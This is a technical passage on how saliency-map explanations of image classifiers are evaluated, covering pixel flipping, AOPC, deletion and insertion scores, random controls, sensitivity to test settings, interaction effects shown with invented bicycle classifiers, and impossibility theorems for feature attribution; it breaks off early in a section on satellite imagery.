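Bach and colleagues first ran the test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They scaled the pixel values to between −1 (white) and 1 (black), so multiplying a value by −1 flips the pixel. The network was 99.2% accurate, and they made the maps with relevance propagation.

Bach and colleagues flipped pixels in images of 1,011 threes and 983 fours. The network's prediction for the true digit fell sharply when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, but only slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. The maps therefore separated pixels that mattered to the network from pixels that did not.

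When they flipped only highly relevant background pixels, the prediction for the true digit again fell quickly. Flipping the most relevant pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. This supports the maps that mark the gap on the left of a 3, even though a viewer who expected them to mark the digit itself might have rejected them.

A similar procedure tests negative relevance. Bach and colleagues computed a map for the wrong class, such as "8" for an image of a 3, and flipped pixels starting with those that counted most strongly against that class. Partway through, the network classified the threes as eights. Turning fours into nines worked less well. The flipped images looked like a noisy blob on a stick, and confidence in "9" rose only moderately.

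Flipping a pixel removes evidence and also adds evidence against the original class. If a black pixel adds $w$ to a linear score, setting it to the neutral value 0 lowers the score by $w$, but flipping it lowers the score by $2w$. Flipping the pixels in the gap of a 3 draws the missing stroke of an 8. Pixels in photographs have no natural opposite value. Bach and colleagues remark that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or the fur of a koala.

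### Removing regions and measuring the area over the curve

Samek and colleagues adapted the test to colour photographs by replacing small regions instead of flipping single pixels. Let $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$ be the regions in order of decreasing relevance, and let $g$ be the operation that replaces one region. Each image in the sequence comes from the one before it:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\bigl(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\bigr)$$

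They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Bigl( f\bigl(x^{(0)}\bigr) - f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr) \Bigr) \right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output for the class, and the angle brackets mean an average over all test images. Each term is the total drop in $f$ after removing $k$ regions. An early drop also counts in every later term, so a good ranking gives a high AOPC.

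Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two sets of scene photographs, SUN397 and MIT Places. They divided each image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and filled the first 100 regions in the ranking with random colours, which altered 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the influence of chance. Running two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

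They compared relevance propagation, sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, which sends a signal backward through the network and discards negative values on the way. They used a random ordering of the regions as a control. Relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second, clearly ahead of the random order.

Sensitivity analysis did better than the random order on MIT Places, at least at first, but worse on SUN397. Both tests used the same classifier, which was trained on images from MIT Places. Samek and colleagues suggest that gradients are less informative on SUN397 because its photographs differ from the training images. If so, a method can work on one set of photographs and fail on another, even with the same classifier.

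The study's five authors had all helped invent relevance propagation. They argue that the test does not favour it, because the test does not depend on relevance adding up to the score. However, the study compares it with only two other methods, and one of these, sensitivity analysis, measures the effect of tiny changes to pixels rather than of removing them.

### Deletion and insertion scores

In the version that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, removal continues until the whole image is gone. The deletion score is the area under the resulting confidence curve. If $h_i$ is the confidence after $i$ of $n$ equal batches, joining the points with straight lines (the trapezoid rule) gives

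$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_{i-1} + h_i}{2}$$

A low score is good because it means confidence fell early. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) uses the same kind of area under the older name "pixel flipping".

The insertion score runs the process in the other direction. It starts with an emptied image, restores the most relevant pixels first, and takes the area under the rising curve:

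$$\text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h'_{i-1} + h'_i}{2}$$

where $h'_i$ is the confidence after restoring $i$ batches. Here a high score is good. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour as the replacement value for deletion, but started insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph.

Four saliency methods were tested on the ImageNet validation images with two networks. One of them, "sliding window", is an occlusion method that covers one square of the image at a time.

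| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE, the paper's own method, scored best in all four columns, although its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG16 was only 0.003. Some advantage was to be expected, because RISE builds its maps in much the same way as the deletion test scores them, by setting pixels to zero and recording the classifier's confidence. The table has no random ordering for comparison, so it does not show how much of each score came from the ranking.

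Insertion and deletion scores can favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that insertion improves when a map is more spread out and deletion improves when it is sharper, and uses this to explain why RISE does especially well on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real photograph, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image that is far from the photograph. That advantage applies mainly to the first steps, since deletion also ends with an empty image.

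### A worked example

Suppose two maps of the same photograph rank its four quarters differently. The table shows the classifier's confidence as the quarters are removed one by one in each map's order, most relevant first. The numbers are invented.

| Share removed | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

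For AOPC, subtract each confidence from 0.90 and average the five differences:

$$\text{AOPC}_A = \frac{0 + 0.40 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.85}{5} = 0.55$$

$$\text{AOPC}_B = \frac{0 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.85}{5} = 0.34$$

For the deletion score, average the confidence at the two ends of each step, and then average the four steps:

$$\text{deletion}_A = \frac{0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.075}{4} \approx 0.32$$

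$$\text{deletion}_B = \frac{0.875 + 0.775 + 0.50 + 0.175}{4} \approx 0.58$$

Map A is better on both measures. This is no coincidence, because each score follows from the other once the two ends of the curve are known. For a single image,

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{(L+1)\bigl(f(x^{(0)}) - \text{AOPC}\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f(x^{(0)}) + f(x^{(L)})\bigr)}{L}$$

For both maps, removal starts from the same photograph and, if it runs to the end, finishes with the same empty image. AOPC and the deletion score therefore always rank maps of that image in the same order when removal runs to the end in equal steps with fixed replacement values. The two scores can disagree if removal stops early, as it did in the experiment by Samek and colleagues, because the curves then end at different heights.

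AOPC has more than one formula. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the zero at the start and divides by the number of removals, which gives 0.69 for map A and about 0.43 for map B.

### Removing the least relevant pixels first

The removal tests so far have removed the highest-ranked pixels first, an order called most relevant first (MoRF). This tests whether high-scoring pixels matter to the classifier. The opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF), tests whether the classifier can do without low-scoring pixels. A LeRF curve should therefore stay high for as long as possible and drop only near the end.

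Suppose that removing the quarters in the reverse of map A's order gives confidences of 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.05. The area under this curve is about 0.69. Restoring the most relevant quarter to an empty image produces the same picture as removing the three least relevant quarters from the full one, so the insertion curve is the LeRF curve read backward, and the insertion score is also 0.69. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) therefore reports only MoRF and LeRF results and notes that they can be converted into deletion and insertion scores. This conversion fails if the deletion and insertion tests use different replacement values, as they did in Petsiuk and colleagues' work.

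Samek and colleagues combined both orders in the area between the perturbation curves:

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Bigl( f\bigl(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\bigr) - f\bigl(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\bigr) \Bigr) \right\rangle$$

For map A this is $(0 + 0.38 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0)/5 \approx 0.30$. A classifier that loses confidence after any change anywhere in the image would have two steep curves with little space between them. Its AOPC could be high, but its ABPC would be close to zero.

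### Control orders

A score such as 0.34 means little without a comparison, because removing pixels in any order eventually destroys the image. The simplest control is to remove them in random order. If random removal in the worked example gave confidences of 0.90, 0.75, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.05, its AOPC would be 0.39, and map B, at 0.34, would be worse than chance.

Some saliency methods have worse deletion scores than a random map. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) tested 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On VGG16, a random map had a deletion score of 0.090, better than 11 of the 13 methods, including LIME at 0.111 and RISE at 0.115. On ResNet-50, it beat four of the 13. But the random map's insertion score was worse than every method's on both networks. It scored 0.352 on ResNet-50, where the weakest method scored 0.513, and 0.239 on VGG16, where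 the weakest scored 0.433.

Removing pixels in random order scatters holes over the whole photograph, while following the order given by most saliency methods removes connected patches. The scattered holes may lower the classifier's confidence by making the image unlike anything in the training data, whether or not they remove evidence. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also added random removal to a pixel-flipping comparison, and concluded that confidence falls both because evidence is lost and because the image no longer resembles the training data. Comparing a map with random removal therefore shows whether its score is weak, but an uninformative map would not always score the same as random removal.

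*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends a second control, which is to search for the removal order that gives the best possible score. Edin and colleagues show why this matters with two linear models that each have four inputs, all equal to 1. The inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the first model's output, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to the second's. Perfectly correct rankings give an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second (in their version of the formula). The scores differ only because the second model concentrates its evidence in fewer inputs.

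They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any order can reach:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

In their experiments on language models, the highest reachable AOPC averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same data, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model but poor for the second. They found eleven published studies that had compared AOPC across models without correcting for this difference. The same calculation applies to images, but finding the highest reachable AOPC takes a lot of computation. Trying every order of removing 100 regions is impossible, and even their faster approximation, which keeps only the five best partial orders at each step, would need tens of thousands of classifier runs per image.

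### Choices that change the score

Besides the replacement value, an experimenter has to choose how many pixels to remove in each batch. Removing the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph one at a time takes 50,176 runs of the classifier after the first, while batches of 1% take about 100. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, warn that removing only a few pixels at a time can also trigger adversarial effects, where a tiny change to an image causes a large change in the output. Large batches avoid this, but the order of the pixels within each batch no longer affects the score. If a single batch contains the whole image, every map gets the same score.

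When two methods' curves cross, their ranking can depend on when the test stops removing pixels. In a comparison on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* found that integrated gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but its curve then levelled off, so a test that stopped early would favour it more than one that ran to the end. The review links the fast initial drop to adversarial effects, which it did not find with occlusion or relevance propagation.

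The choice between confidence and the raw class score can reverse the ranking of two maps. Suppose a two-class classifier gives "boat" a score of 6 and the alternative a score that stays at 0. Removing three batches of pixels lowers the boat score to 2, 2 and 0 under one map, and to 5, 0 and 0 under another. Measured on the scores, AOPC is 3.50 for the first map and 3.25 for the second. Measured on confidence, it is 0.18 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The ranking reverses because a fall in score from 6 to 2 lowers confidence only from 0.998 to 0.88. Danese and colleagues compute their ImageNet maps for the raw score but evaluate them on confidence.

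Another choice is whether to keep the sign of the relevance scores. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) found that LeRF curves rose at first when pixels were ranked by signed scores, because the lowest-ranked pixels were evidence against the class. The rise disappeared when absolute values were used.

The four-patch boat classifier from the first section shows how much the treatment of signs can matter. Map A, which is exactly correct, gives the water 4, the hull 1, the sail 0 and the sky −1. Blackening the patches in that order gives an AOPC of 0.48 on confidence. If the experimenter ignores signs, the sky ties with the hull and may come second. In that case, confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.73 at that step and AOPC drops to 0.34, even though the map and the classifier are the same. Some methods, such as sensitivity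 analysis, produce only positive values, so they leave the experimenter no choice.

Wickstrøm and colleagues measured how far such choices could change a comparison. They varied the batch size, the replacement value and whether to normalise the relevance scores, using only options common in published work. Then they searched for the settings that most favoured each of three methods. The table shows their results for 500 chest X-rays from the PneumoniaMNIST data set (lower scores are better). KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values.

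| Method | Usual settings | Chosen to favour relevance propagation | Chosen to favour gradients | Chosen to favour KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | **21.31** | **43.53** | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Plain gradients | 23.28 | 47.42 | **19.61** | 19.95 |
| KernelSHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | **19.55** |

Each method could get the best score if the settings were chosen to favor it. The scores are comparable only within a column, since Wickstrøm and colleagues do not appear to divide the area by the number of steps, and some of the winning margins are small. On ImageNet, however, where they tested 100 photographs, plain gradients had the best score under the usual settings and under all three sets of chosen settings.

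One suggested remedy is to rank the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and average the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a convenient result, though someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the procedure is nominally the same. Danese and colleagues used the original RISE deletion code and number of masks, but RISE scored 0.130 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.108 in the 2018 RISE paper. They used a smaller sample of ImageNet photographs, which may explain some of the difference.

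### Very large images

Equal batches work badly when the evidence fills a tiny part of the image. Danese and colleagues study photographs of industrial defects and microscope images of lymph nodes, in which the relevant structure may occupy less than 0.01% of the picture. An 8,192 × 8,192 image has about 67 million pixels, so a 1% batch contains about 671,000. The first batch can remove all the evidence, along with about a hundred times as many irrelevant pixels.

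For these images they space the deletion steps logarithmically, from $2^{-18}$ of the image to all of it. On the 8,192-pixel image, the first step removes just 256 pixels. They rescale the output so that 1 corresponds to the intact image and 0 to the fully grey one, and measure the area on a logarithmic axis. With $s(p)$ as the rescaled output after removing a share $p$, this amounts to

$$D_{\log} = \frac{1}{18}\int_{-18}^{0} s(2^u)\,du$$

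Suppose a tumour fills 0.01% of an image, and the classifier's output stays at 1 until the last of the tumour is gone, then drops to 0. One map ranks the tumour first. Another ranks it behind many irrelevant pixels, so the last of it goes only when 1% of the image has been removed. When pixels are removed in steps of 1%, both maps get a deletion score of 0.005. On the logarithmic scale, the first gets about 0.26 and the second about 0.63.

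The top of the ranking dominates the result because every doubling of the removed area has equal weight. Half of the score depends on the first 0.2% of the image. This weighting suits a search for a small defect, but not a scene whose evidence is spread widely.

On the defect photographs in the Real-IAD collection, Danese and colleagues' new method, WaFR, had the best (lowest) score, 0.737. Random maps scored 0.927 and LIME scored 1.130. LIME's score is above 1 because removing the regions it ranked highest often raised the output above its level for the intact image. On the other two collections, WaFR came second, but the differences from the best method were not statistically significant.

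Danese and colleagues changed the test again for complete microscope slides, which contain between 1 and 5.5 billion pixels. They removed between 0.1% and 10% of the tissue patches, starting with the highest-ranked, and averaged the classifier's confidence in "tumour" over the course of the removal. WaFR did better than occlusion, RISE and another method based on Shapley values, but worse than Grad-CAM, which can use the network's internals.

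## Relevance scores when pixels act together

Because deletion and insertion scores use only the order of the pixels, maps that look different can get identical scores. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) showed this in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* with four versions of a saliency map of a bird photograph. The versions concentrated the relevance to different degrees but kept the same pixel ranking. A viewer may conclude that a region with ten times the relevance of another matters ten times as much, but neither score can be used to check that.

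Gomez and colleagues propose three further measures. Sparsity is the highest relevance in the map divided by the average, after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1. It describes how concentrated a map is, but it never consults the classifier, so it is not a measure of fidelity. The other two measure what they call calibration. A map is perfectly calibrated if the ratio between the relevance of any two regions equals the ratio between their effects on the output. Deletion correlation (DC) and insertion correlation (IC) test a weaker, linear version of this:

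$$\text{DC} = \text{corr}_k\bigl(s_k,\; h_{k-1} - h_k\bigr), \qquad \text{IC} = \text{corr}_k\bigl(s_k,\; h'_k - h'_{k-1}\bigr)$$

Here $s_k$ is the relevance of the region removed or restored at step $k$, and $h_k$ and $h'_k$ are the classifier's confidence after that step.

On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species, DC ranged from 0.31 to 0.57 across six kinds of map and was highest for RISE. IC ranged from −0.12 to −0.04, so the size of the scores was almost uncorrelated with how much each restored region raised confidence. Gomez and colleagues do not consider this a fault in the methods, since nobody had designed them to be calibrated.

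Calibration may also be impossible for any map. Both correlations use a region's effect when it is removed, after other regions are already gone. If two regions carry the same evidence, removing the first has little effect, but then removing the second has a large one. A region's effect therefore depends on when it is removed, while the map gives it a single score.

### Measures that test the size of the scores

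Four other measures compare relevance with the effect of removal, without following the map's ranking. Let $R_i$ be the relevance of pixel $i$, $f$ the classifier's output for the class, and $\Delta(S)$ the drop in that output when the experimenter replaces a set of pixels $S$:

$$\Delta(S) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})$$

The single-pixel faithfulness correlation that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018 removes one pixel at a time from the intact image:

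$$\text{corr}_i\bigl(R_i,\; \Delta(\{i\})\bigr)$$

Sensitivity-n, from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extends the comparison to sets. A map satisfies it if, for every set of exactly $n$ pixels, their relevance adds up to the drop that their joint removal causes:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = \Delta(S) \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with } |S| = n$$

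Maps of deep networks rarely meet this exactly, so in practice researchers measure how closely the two sides correlate over randomly chosen sets. Bhatt and colleagues defined the same correlation in 2020 as a measure in its own right, often called μFidelity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give it as

$$\mu\text{Fidelity} = \text{corr}_{S:\,|S|=n}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S} R_i,\; \Delta(S)\Bigr)$$

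With $n = 1$ this is the single-pixel correlation.

Infidelity, introduced by Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, measures the size of the error instead:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The vector $I$ is a random change subtracted from the image, and $\phi_i$ is the relevance of pixel $i$ per unit of change, as in a gradient. The product $\phi^\top I$ is therefore the drop in the classifier's output that the map predicts, and lower infidelity is better. Doubling every score in a map changes its infidelity but not its correlations. Infidelity also depends on how the experimenter draws $I$. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing saliency methods minimise infidelity, each for a different kind of change, so the choice of changes can determine which method scores best.

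All four measures add up the relevance of separate pixels, on the assumption that the sum tracks the pixels' joint effect. This assumption is safe for a linear classifier but fails when pixels act together.

### Two bicycle classifiers

Suppose a photograph of a bicycle against a wall consists of four patches: front wheel, rear wheel, saddle and wall. Let $a$, $b$ and $s$ be 1 if the front wheel, rear wheel and saddle are visible and 0 if they have been removed. Two invented classifiers compute the score for "bicycle" as follows:

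$$f_{\text{either}} = 4\min(a+b,\,1) + s, \qquad f_{\text{both}} = 4ab + s$$

The either-wheel classifier requires only one wheel, and the both-wheels classifier two. Neither uses the wall, and both give the intact photograph a score of 5.

| Patches removed | Drop, either-wheel classifier | Drop, both-wheels classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | 0 | 4 |
| Rear wheel | 0 | 4 |
| Saddle | 1 | 1 |
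| Wall | 0 | 0 |
| Both wheels | 4 | 4 |
| Everything | 5 | 5 |

In the either-wheel classifier, removing one wheel changes nothing and removing both destroys most of the score. The four single effects add up to only 1, although the total is 5. In the both-wheels classifier they add up to 9, because each wheel's removal costs the full 4 points. The interaction between the wheels is the joint effect minus the single effects:

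$$\Delta(\{a,b\}) - \Delta(\{a\}) - \Delta(\{b\})$$

This is +4 for the either-wheel classifier, where the wheels are redundant, and −4 for the both-wheels classifier, where they depend on each other.

Plain gradients equal the single effects here, so the gradient map of the either-wheel classifier is (0, 0, 1, 0), which marks the saddle and leaves both wheels blank. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe the same failure with a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole output. They proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. For the either-wheel classifier, both integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the map (2, 2, 1, 0).

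The table below lists scores for this shared-credit map, the gradient map, and a map that gives all the credit for the wheels to the front one, (4, 0, 1, 0). The pair columns use all six pairs of patches.

| Classifier | Map | Single-patch correlation | μFidelity, pairs | Infidelity, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-wheel | Shared credit (2, 2, 1, 0) | −0.17 | 0.71 | 2.67 |
| Either-wheel | Gradient (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.12 | 2.67 |
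| Either-wheel | Front wheel only (4, 0, 1, 0) | −0.09 | 0.36 | 5.33 |
| Both-wheels | Shared credit (2, 2, 1, 0) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 2.67 |
| Both-wheels | Gradient (4, 4, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.67 |
| Both-wheels | Front wheel only (4, 0, 1, 0) | 0.49 | 0.36 | 5.33 |

For the either-wheel classifier, the single-patch correlation gives a perfect score to the gradient map, which ignores both wheels, and a negative score to the shared-credit map, which credits them equally. Removing patches in pairs reverses this ranking. Infidelity gives both maps the same score, because the gradient map has one large error, on the pair of wheels, while the shared-credit map has four smaller ones, on the pairs that contain a single wheel.

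No map can satisfy Sensitivity-n for both $n = 1$ and $n = 2$ on either classifier. With $n = 1$, every score must equal the single effect of its patch. With $n = 2$, the wheels' scores must then add up to their joint effect, which is impossible when the interaction is not zero. The shared-credit map satisfies only $n = 4$, where the whole map has to add up to 5.

Minimising infidelity does not solve the problem either. For the either-wheel classifier, the map with the lowest infidelity over pairs of patches gives each wheel 1.33, the saddle 0.33 and the wall −0.67, and its infidelity is 0.89. The wall is the only patch whose role is beyond dispute. It has no influence on this classifier, but the map gives it a negative score because that compensates for errors elsewhere.

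### Necessity and sufficiency

Saying that a classifier uses a region can mean that the region is necessary, so the classifier fails without it, or that the region is sufficient, so the classifier succeeds with it alone. Each wheel is nearly sufficient but not necessary for the either-wheel classifier, and necessary but far from sufficient for the both-wheels classifier.

Deletion tests whether the top-ranked pixels are necessary by removing them and leaving the rest, while insertion tests whether they are sufficient by showing them alone. The table compares two rankings by the area under the score curve, divided by the intact score of 5. Both tests replace patches in the same way.

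| Classifier | Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-wheel | Front wheel, rear wheel, saddle, wall | **0.425** | 0.775 |
| Either-wheel | Front wheel, saddle, rear wheel, wall | 0.575 | **0.825** |
| Both-wheels | Front wheel, rear wheel, saddle, wall | 0.225 | **0.575** |
| Both-wheels | Front wheel, saddle, rear wheel, wall | **0.175** | 0.425 |

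For both classifiers, the deletion and insertion tests favor different rankings. The either-wheel classifier fails only when both wheels are removed, so a good deletion ranking puts both at the top. Restoring one wheel is enough for it to succeed and the second adds nothing, so a good insertion ranking puts the saddle right after the first wheel. The pattern is reversed for the both-wheels classifier, which fails when one wheel is removed and gains nothing when only one is restored.

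Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, apply the distinction to real networks. They note that slightly changing a pixel can have a large effect on the output even though the same information is present elsewhere in the image. Their method, SEAMS, looks for a small region that preserves a network's output when the rest of the image is replaced by blur and distorted copies of the photograph. SEAMS often kept different regions for different architectures while preserving their outputs about equally well. As with Carter and colleagues' sufficient subsets, a region other than the one selected might have worked just as well.

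Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity and tests of necessity and sufficiency can contradict one another even for a well-behaved classifier. In their example, the input has four features and a score of 20, and removing a feature never raises the score. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They rate three maps by infidelity over these single removals, by the drop in score after removing the two top-ranked features, and by the drop after keeping only those two.

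| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Drop after removing top two (higher is better) | Drop after keeping only top two (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 14 | 19 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 15 | **13** |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | **19** | 14 |

Each map scores better on one measure. The map with zero infidelity exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features are the worst pair to keep and the least damaging pair to remove.

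Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these measures test different claims rather than measuring one quantity with different errors. The scores alone do not show which claim is meant, so whoever uses a map has to decide whether they need to know what the classifier depends on or what is enough for it. This explains disagreements like the ones over the wheels, where each ranking is correct for at least one claim. A map that ranked the wall first and the wheels last would still be a poor one, because it would do worse on both tests for both classifiers.

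### When one ranking is best at every size

Under one condition, a single ranking can give the best set of pixels to keep at every size. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state it as part of a method for optimising insertion and deletion scores directly. Let $T_n^*$ be the set of $n$ features that best preserves the output when all others are replaced. The condition, which they call monotonicity, is

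$$T_n^* \subset T_{n+1}^* \quad \text{for every } n$$

Monotonicity requires that the best single feature belong to the best pair, the best pair to the best three, and so on. If it holds, one can rank the features by adding one at a time to move from each best set to the next. The insertion curve for this ranking reaches the highest possible value at every step, so the area under it is also the largest possible. Møller and colleagues note that monotonicity follows from the stricter assumption that the output is a sum of separate contributions from the features.

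The both-wheels classifier does not meet the condition. When only one patch can stay visible, the saddle is the best choice, because it scores 1 and a lone wheel scores 0. The best pair is the two wheels, which together score 4. Since this pair does not include the saddle, no ranking can give the best choice at both sizes. The ranking with the largest insertion area puts the two wheels first, so it scores 0 at the first step and 4 at the second.

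The condition concerns which patches to keep, and the either-wheel classifier satisfies it, since the best sets are one wheel, then that wheel and the saddle, and then those two plus either remaining patch. Møller and colleagues say that their result carries over to deletion, and it does for the curve they define, which always keeps the top-ranked features and removes the lowest-ranked ones. The usual deletion test removes the top-ranked features first, so the sets that must nest are the most damaging ones to remove. In the either-wheel classifier these do not nest, because the most damaging single patch to remove is the saddle and the most damaging pair is the two wheels.

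A classifier can therefore have a perfect insertion ranking but no perfect deletion ranking, or the reverse. When there is no perfect ranking, the best attainable area under the curve is a compromise across different numbers of inserted or deleted pixels, and two maps with similar areas may do well at different numbers. Plotting the whole curve at least shows where each map does well.

### What one number per pixel cannot express

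The trouble in the bicycle examples comes from giving every patch its own number. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study how large the resulting errors must be. For a set of features $S$ restored to an empty image, they define the insertion error as

$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Bigl| f(x_S) - f(0) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Bigr|$$

where $x_S$ is the image with only $S$ present and $\alpha_i$ is the contribution assigned to feature $i$. They then add up the errors over every possible set. For functions built from two overlapping products of features, they prove a lower bound on this total that no choice of contributions can beat. The computed bound grows roughly exponentially with the number of features. Part of that growth is built into the measure, since the number of sets doubles with every added feature, so the total alone does not show that the average error per set gets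 worse.

Scoring groups of features removes the error. You et al. prove that a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups to reach zero insertion and deletion error. Each group's score counts only when the whole group is visible. For the both-wheels classifier, a score of 4 for the pair of wheels and 1 for the saddle is enough. The either-wheel classifier needs 4 for each wheel, −4 for the pair and 1 for the saddle. The −4 cancels the score of the second wheel, which adds nothing once the first is visible. However, a photograph with thousands of pixels has too many possible groups to list, and a map with one colour per pixel cannot show group scores.

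The shared-credit map is (2, 2, 1, 0) for both classifiers, although they respond in opposite ways to the loss of a single wheel. A reader therefore cannot tell from the map which classifier it came from.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image. When a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would receive alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-value methods, have both properties.

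The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes by up to $\delta$ in either direction. The person has two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this pixel" and "the output falls with it", and must decide between them from the saliency map alone. Let specificity be the guaranteed probability of a correct decision when the first hypothesis holds, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then for every decision rule,

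$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

A coin flip already achieves a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.5. The proof constructs two models that differ near the image in exactly the way the person wants to detect. It then adjusts each model outside that neighbourhood until the feature receives the same relevance in both. This is possible because a complete method has to account for everything between the baseline and the image, including behaviour far from the image.

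The result rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest. A black baseline meets this for a bright pixel but not for one that is already black.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow any chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size qualify, but linear models do not.

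The guarantee also has to hold for every model in the class, so a map could still be informative in practice if training never produces the pairs used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with the simple models $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. With a suitable baseline, they prove that the sign of the relevance is wrong at $x = 1$ for between a quarter and a half of these models. They also tested trained networks on three image collections, with ten networks per collection and 20 images per network. On a sample of ten pixels per image, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at whether raising a pixel's value raised the output, and at whether the output was sensitive to that pixel at all.

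Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did no better on these images, although the theorem does not cover them in the same way. The results may be due as much to the test as to the maps, because the experiment changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, which barely changes an image classifier's output. A removal test replaces whole regions, often with the same baseline that the method used, and the theorem does not rule out that a map can predict the effect of that change.

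What the theorem does rule out is an inference that people often make from a single score. Relevance of zero does not show that a classifier ignores a pixel, and positive relevance does not show that brightening the pixel would raise the output. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. If its output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the input, then $n$ random queries detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

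$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

and never report an effect that is absent. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries suffice for a 92% chance of detecting the effect of one pixel. For ten pixels that may act together, such as those under a watermark, the number rises to about 20,000, because the space of combinations grows exponentially.

### Evidence spread over the whole image

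Satellite images contain large-scale redundancy. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, describe a scene that a classifier labelled "agricultural land" with 0.90 confidence. Blacking out a rectangle of farmland raised the confidence to 0.99. With most of the image blacked out, it was still 0.38.

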